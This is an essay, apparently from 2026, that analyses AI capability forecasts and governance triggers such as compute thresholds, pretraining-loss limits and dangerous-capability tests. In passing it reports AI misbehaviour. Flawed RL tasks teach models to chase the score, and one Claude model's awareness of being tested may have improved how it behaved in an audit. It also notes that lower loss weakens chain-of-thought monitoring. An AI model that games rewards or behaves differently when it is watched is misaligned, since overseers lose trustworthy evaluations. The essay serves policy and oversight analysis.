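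The other forecast dates from early 2026. METR (2026) had just added longer tasks to its suite, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Some forecasters attributed the fast growth to scaling up RL. They expected growth to return in 2026 or 2027 to its older pace, a doubling every seven months, once RL took up a large share of compute.

METR's original tasks could not have settled the question. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Over the next 300 days, the leading horizon would grow to about 124 hours if it doubled every 89 days, or about 32 hours if it doubled every seven months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the tasks could not reliably measure either outcome. The same page reports no evidence that growth was slowing, but its latest measurement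 is from May.

METR published newer evidence on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A slowdown in 2026 therefore looks unlikely for tasks that a computer can check. The forecast also covered 2027, so its period hasn't ended.

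A forecast about time horizons should give a growth rate instead of a number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even so, equal growth rates may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

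The strongest evidence of slower progress comes from AI use inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. But staff may hand over harder and vaguer tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the growth. Rerunning old and new models on a fixed set of such tasks would show how much growth was hidden.

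Other forecasters expected too little progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast that the leading time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Cotra had started from 5 hours and mostly extended the trend since 2019. Opus 4.6 closed half the gap to 24 hours within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The choice of trend mattered more than anything else in the forecast, since doubling every 89 days would have turned 5 hours into about 85 in a year.

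In August, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance, even with its most aggressive settings, that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive the 1.7 figure from METR's report on Anthropic, and they now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. The figure, and therefore the forecast's error, depends on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up in 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

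### Two opposite errors

The simpler mistake is to extend a stalled metric's trend. OpenAI's o3 had a pretraining loss of 0.902 in April 2025. At the old rate of decline, the loss would have reached about 0.867 by November 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761 that month. A capability forecast based on loss would have been further off, because OpenAI's models had improved greatly from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss.

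The opposite mistake is to assume that another axis will always take over. People who assume this can explain any flat result by saying the next source of progress has not appeared yet, so no evidence could change their minds. History seems to support them partly because people remember the technologies that had successors. A successor can also be weaker than what it replaces, as when Amdahl's law and dark silicon limited the gains from adding processor cores.

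To make the belief testable, a forecaster can say in advance how likely the checks are to find a new axis if there is one. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that progress has moved, and thinks that a full set of checks would detect this 70% of the time. If the checks find nothing, the probability falls to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) = 55%

A second failure six months later, with new models and tests, lowers the probability to 26%, and a third lowers it to 10%. These figures assume that the failures are independent. If the same weak scaffold caused all three, the probability should fall much less. A forecaster who still says 80% after three careful searches is ignoring the evidence.

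### What would count as a true plateau

An evaluator should be willing to say that AI capability has reached a plateau if all of the following hold for a year.

- **Tests:** The newest models do no better than older ones on several sound tests with plenty of room left, and they solve no important tasks that earlier models could not.
- **Token budgets:** The generations score the same at every budget from 1 million to 100 million tokens, whether a model makes one long attempt or several short ones.
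- **Scaffolds:** The result is the same in a minimal scaffold, the old one, the new one and each vendor's own.
- **Prices:** The best score available for $1, $10 or $100 a task has stopped rising, and the cost of reaching a fixed score has stopped falling.
- **Developers:** At least three leading companies have released major new models during the year.

A flat year on the ECI is enough to rule out a mere slowdown. Two flat quarters are evidence against the old pace, but at half that pace capability would rise by only 3.5 points in six months, which noise could easily hide. Over a year it would rise by 7 points, and the index would show no gain only about 0.5% of the time.

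The tests need to be easy enough, as well as hard enough, to show differences between models. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. If every generation scores zero on such a task, it is still too hard for all of them, and the scores can't show whether they are getting closer. Partial credit, or an easier version that the best models sometimes pass, would make progress visible.

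Released models can also stop improving while unreleased ones get better. If companies hold back their best systems, or governments limit training, the evaluator should say only that released models have plateaued, and look for evidence from inside the companies before concluding that the technology has too.

Even a plateau that meets every condition may end, as the one in OpenAI's pretraining loss did in 2026. To forecast that a plateau will last, an evaluator also needs to know what is causing it and why developers cannot remove the cause.

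## When rules are tied to one metric

Governments and AI companies also use metrics to decide when a rule applies. A law may require safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A company may promise not to release a model that scores above a certain level on a test until the company has better safeguards. If progress then moves to an area the metric doesn't measure, the rule no longer covers the models it was written for. Changing a law can take years, much longer than the day a forecaster might need to correct the same mistake.

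### The compute thresholds in force

| Law | Training compute | Other conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | The European Commission can also designate models below the line | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a report with each new frontier model; large companies also publish a safety framework |

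机器之心 reports that New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model above its own compute threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can contest this.

Both laws count computation beyond pretraining. California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later modifications, and the EU Act's recitals mention fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Neither law counts the computation customers use to run the finished model.

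Lawmakers had good reasons to choose compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling up pretraining took large amounts of scarce chips and energy, so regulators could see which companies were doing it. Scaling laws also let regulators predict roughly how big an advance a training run would bring. Developers know the planned compute before training starts, so a rule can apply before anyone knows what the model can do.

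### How a stronger model can fall below the line

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model trained with C operations will have an equal below a threshold T after

t = log(C/T) / log(6) years

For example, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) puts post-training for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 10^26 operations. With a similar amount for pretraining, the total is about 2 × 10^26. By the formula, a developer could match Grok 4 while staying below California's threshold after about five months, and below the EU's after about 20 months.

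Developers have since surpassed it. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, fall below California's threshold, while on these figures the less capable Grok 4 is above it. 机器之心 also reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run, even without limiting its own pace.

Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. At a sixfold improvement each year, lowering the threshold tenfold delays the same problem by about 15 months. It would also cover many more models, though a revenue test can exempt small companies. But that test would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell from the heaviest duties, whatever it built.

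### What inference scaling does to a threshold

Ord wrote *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The report considers what happens if developers rely more on inference-time compute. It cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference-time compute can help as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, with gains often levelling off after a few tenfold increases.

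If that ratio holds over two tenfold increases, using 100 times the inference-time compute improves performance as much as using 9 to 100 times the training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold, could then perform like one trained with between 1.8 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, with no change in its official training compute.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for.

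- **Limiting harm from a few malicious users.** This purpose fares worst. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only a few very good answers and can pay for long reasoning. Ord notes that inference scaling lets more models reach the necessary performance, and some of them will be below the line.
- **Preparing for effects on the whole economy.** Here a threshold holds up better. If each copy of a model needs 100 times the compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first human-level systems might even cost more than human workers, which would give governments time to study them.
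- **Predicting what a model can do.** A single prediction no longer works, because performance depends on what each user spends.
- **Finding the companies that need oversight.** This purpose largely survives, since frontier research still takes a great deal of compute. But a company's total compute is a better guide to this than the size of its largest training run.

Ord also considers developers who use inference during training, distilling long reasoning into later models. A law that counts the compute used to generate training data would include some of this inference. But a company could keep its best model private and use it for this work, and Ord warns that policymakers would then know less about the state of the art.

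Ord expected pretraining to advance slowly, but the losses of 2026 were evidence against that. The point about malicious users still holds, because it depends only on some models below the threshold improving with longer reasoning.

### Pachocki's proposal

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve in November 2026, he proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

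*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects trouble when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He predicts new transformative capabilities at that level but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. At the company's 2026 pace, its loss would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four, so developers would have to agree on common limits very quickly. They would have longer if much of the recent fall came from a backlog of old research.

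Loss has a clear advantage over compute as the basis for such a limit. If a better algorithm makes a model stronger with the same 10^26 operations, the compute figure stays the same but the loss falls. A METR staff member, speaking personally in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, called loss a much better direction than compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency. Kaplan agrees that loss reflects a model's capability far better than total training compute does. Developers can also measure loss before RL begins, and it may give warning of capabilities that nobody has written a test for.

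Compute, however, is easier to check from outside. Regulators can look for chips and power stations, but to learn a model's loss they have to trust the developer or rely on an auditor with access to the model.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. Losses are hard to compare between companies. A loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular danger that a test could confirm, and it leaves out advances made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

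The first of these has a technical fix. Davidmanheim says Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. A third party could run every model on the same text and divide each total loss by the number of characters. Larsen and colleagues think a shared test set would be fairly easy to make. It would have to stay secret, or developers could train on it.

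### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan's reply of 4 December welcomes the idea of shared limits but gives three reasons not to base them on loss.

First, loss misses gains from RL. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out that a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Larsen and colleagues answer that this makes the limit incomplete, but harmful only if it replaces better rules. The gap could be large, though, because they also think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

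Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. According to 机器之心, he mentions changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, or tolerating a mismatch between the training and test data formats. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after RL. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would do the company almost no harm. To lower its score on a capability index, however, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

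Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so one Z in the test text makes its average loss infinite. An infinite loss is obvious, but a smaller distortion might go unnoticed. If a model gives a probability of one in 10 billion to a token that makes up a thousandth of the text, each appearance adds about 23 to the total loss, and together they raise the average by 0.023. That would hide most of the 0.028 improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

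Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to see whether its loss drops suddenly. They would still face disputes in which no one is trying to evade the rules. For example, a company might adopt a new training objective because it works better, and rules written for next-token prediction would not cover it.

The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more intensive RL on smaller base models, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. A faulty RL task can teach a model to pursue the score in ways nobody wanted. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and it says flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

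Kaplan also reports results from automated alignment audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

These figures only weakly support the objection. They compare base models of different strength and don't vary the amount of RL, so they can't show that more RL makes a model worse. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and points out that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have improved its behaviour during the audit.

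Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring the chain of thought reveals less. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with pretraining. Neither company has published an experiment that compares the two risks directly, for instance by giving a small base model enough RL to match a larger one and then auditing both.

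A limit on loss also leaves developers free to keep finding better pretraining methods without using them. If someone broke the limit or the industry lifted it, developers could apply all those methods at once, as OpenAI may have done with its own unused methods in 2026. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. They still support a loss limit alone, because even a temporary delay provides more time, but they prefer other ways of slowing development.

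### Using several triggers

Pachocki's proposal already includes "other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss, rather than whether to combine metrics. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A rule with several triggers must specify how they combine. Suppose each of four triggers has a 5% chance of going off by mistake. If any one of them is enough to stop a developer, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. If all four have to go off and each detects a real danger 80% of the time, the rule catches only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of real dangers. These figures assume independent errors, but the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers exists even without that assumption. A reasonable compromise would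 be to require further tests when one trigger goes off and a pause when two do.

Developers also have to agree on how to measure each trigger. In Anthropic's published comparison, the Claude models ran in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in a public one. If the limit were a fixed score, a company could stay below it by testing its model in a weaker configuration.

### Capability tests and when to repeat them

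Many company safety frameworks already use dangerous capabilities as triggers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which a developer specifies in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In one kind of test, some novices attempt a simulation of the key steps with the model and others attempt it without, to measure how much the model raises their success rate.

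Testing for a dangerous capability directly tracks the danger more closely than compute or loss does, whatever the source of the progress. But the result depends on how hard the testers try. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget raised one model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, so a trigger set at 2 hours would have gone off only with the larger budget. The rule should therefore state the token budget, tools and number of attempts, and base them on what a determined attacker could afford.

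Good tests of this kind are expensive, mostly because experts have to design them and some need human participants. They may also be too weak for the job. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that such commitments give them. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Tests can also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, and Pachocki thinks loss has an advantage here.

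One test before release isn't enough either. A new scaffold requires no training compute and doesn't change pretraining loss, but in one set of experiments the choice of scaffold changed a model's score by up to 13 points. A rule could require new tests whenever the developer releases a new scaffold, allows much larger token budgets or cuts the price of a task tenfold. If such changes come every month and the tests take three weeks, testing becomes almost continuous.

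Repeated tests would still miss scaffolds that customers build for themselves, especially around models whose weights anyone can download. Regulators could allow for this with a safety margin. If scaffolds have added up to 13 points in the past, they would set the trigger 13 points below the level that causes concern. Some harmless models would then face the full set of rules.

### Looking inside the companies

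Rules that apply at release don't cover what a company does with a model beforehand. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 6.9 points higher on the AECI than its best released model, Fable 5.2. If the concern is that AI will speed up AI development, the internal model matters more.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the company plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to 机器之心.

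METR's assessment of Anthropic shows the main weakness of this arrangement, which is that outsiders have to trust the evaluator's judgement. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but not the redacted material, which Anthropic withheld to keep useful information from competitors. Each additional evaluator also adds a way for secrets to leak, and a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it. A legal right of access for a government body would prevent the company from withdrawing access, but outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator, and secrets could still leak.

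Another approach is to limit the compute a company uses to improve capabilities, whatever the method. Moving money from pretraining to RL would not get around such a limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that companies could not avoid by relabelling their work. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would also restrict safety research and outside access to models. They exempt some of that work and count doubtful cases as capabilities research. Auditors would need detailed records of how a company uses its chips. Progress could also continue as algorithms improved. Once the limit ended, a company could move the spared compute back to capabilities work, which Larsen and colleagues expect would cause a spike in progress.

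Amodei's proposal would apply to a new frontier model regardless of its capability score. After finishing the model, a company would wait a fixed time before using it to develop stronger AI, and evaluators would test it in the meantime. The company loses research time even when the model turns out to be harmless. The rule also has to define "new model", because a company that improves a model continuously through RL could call each version an update.
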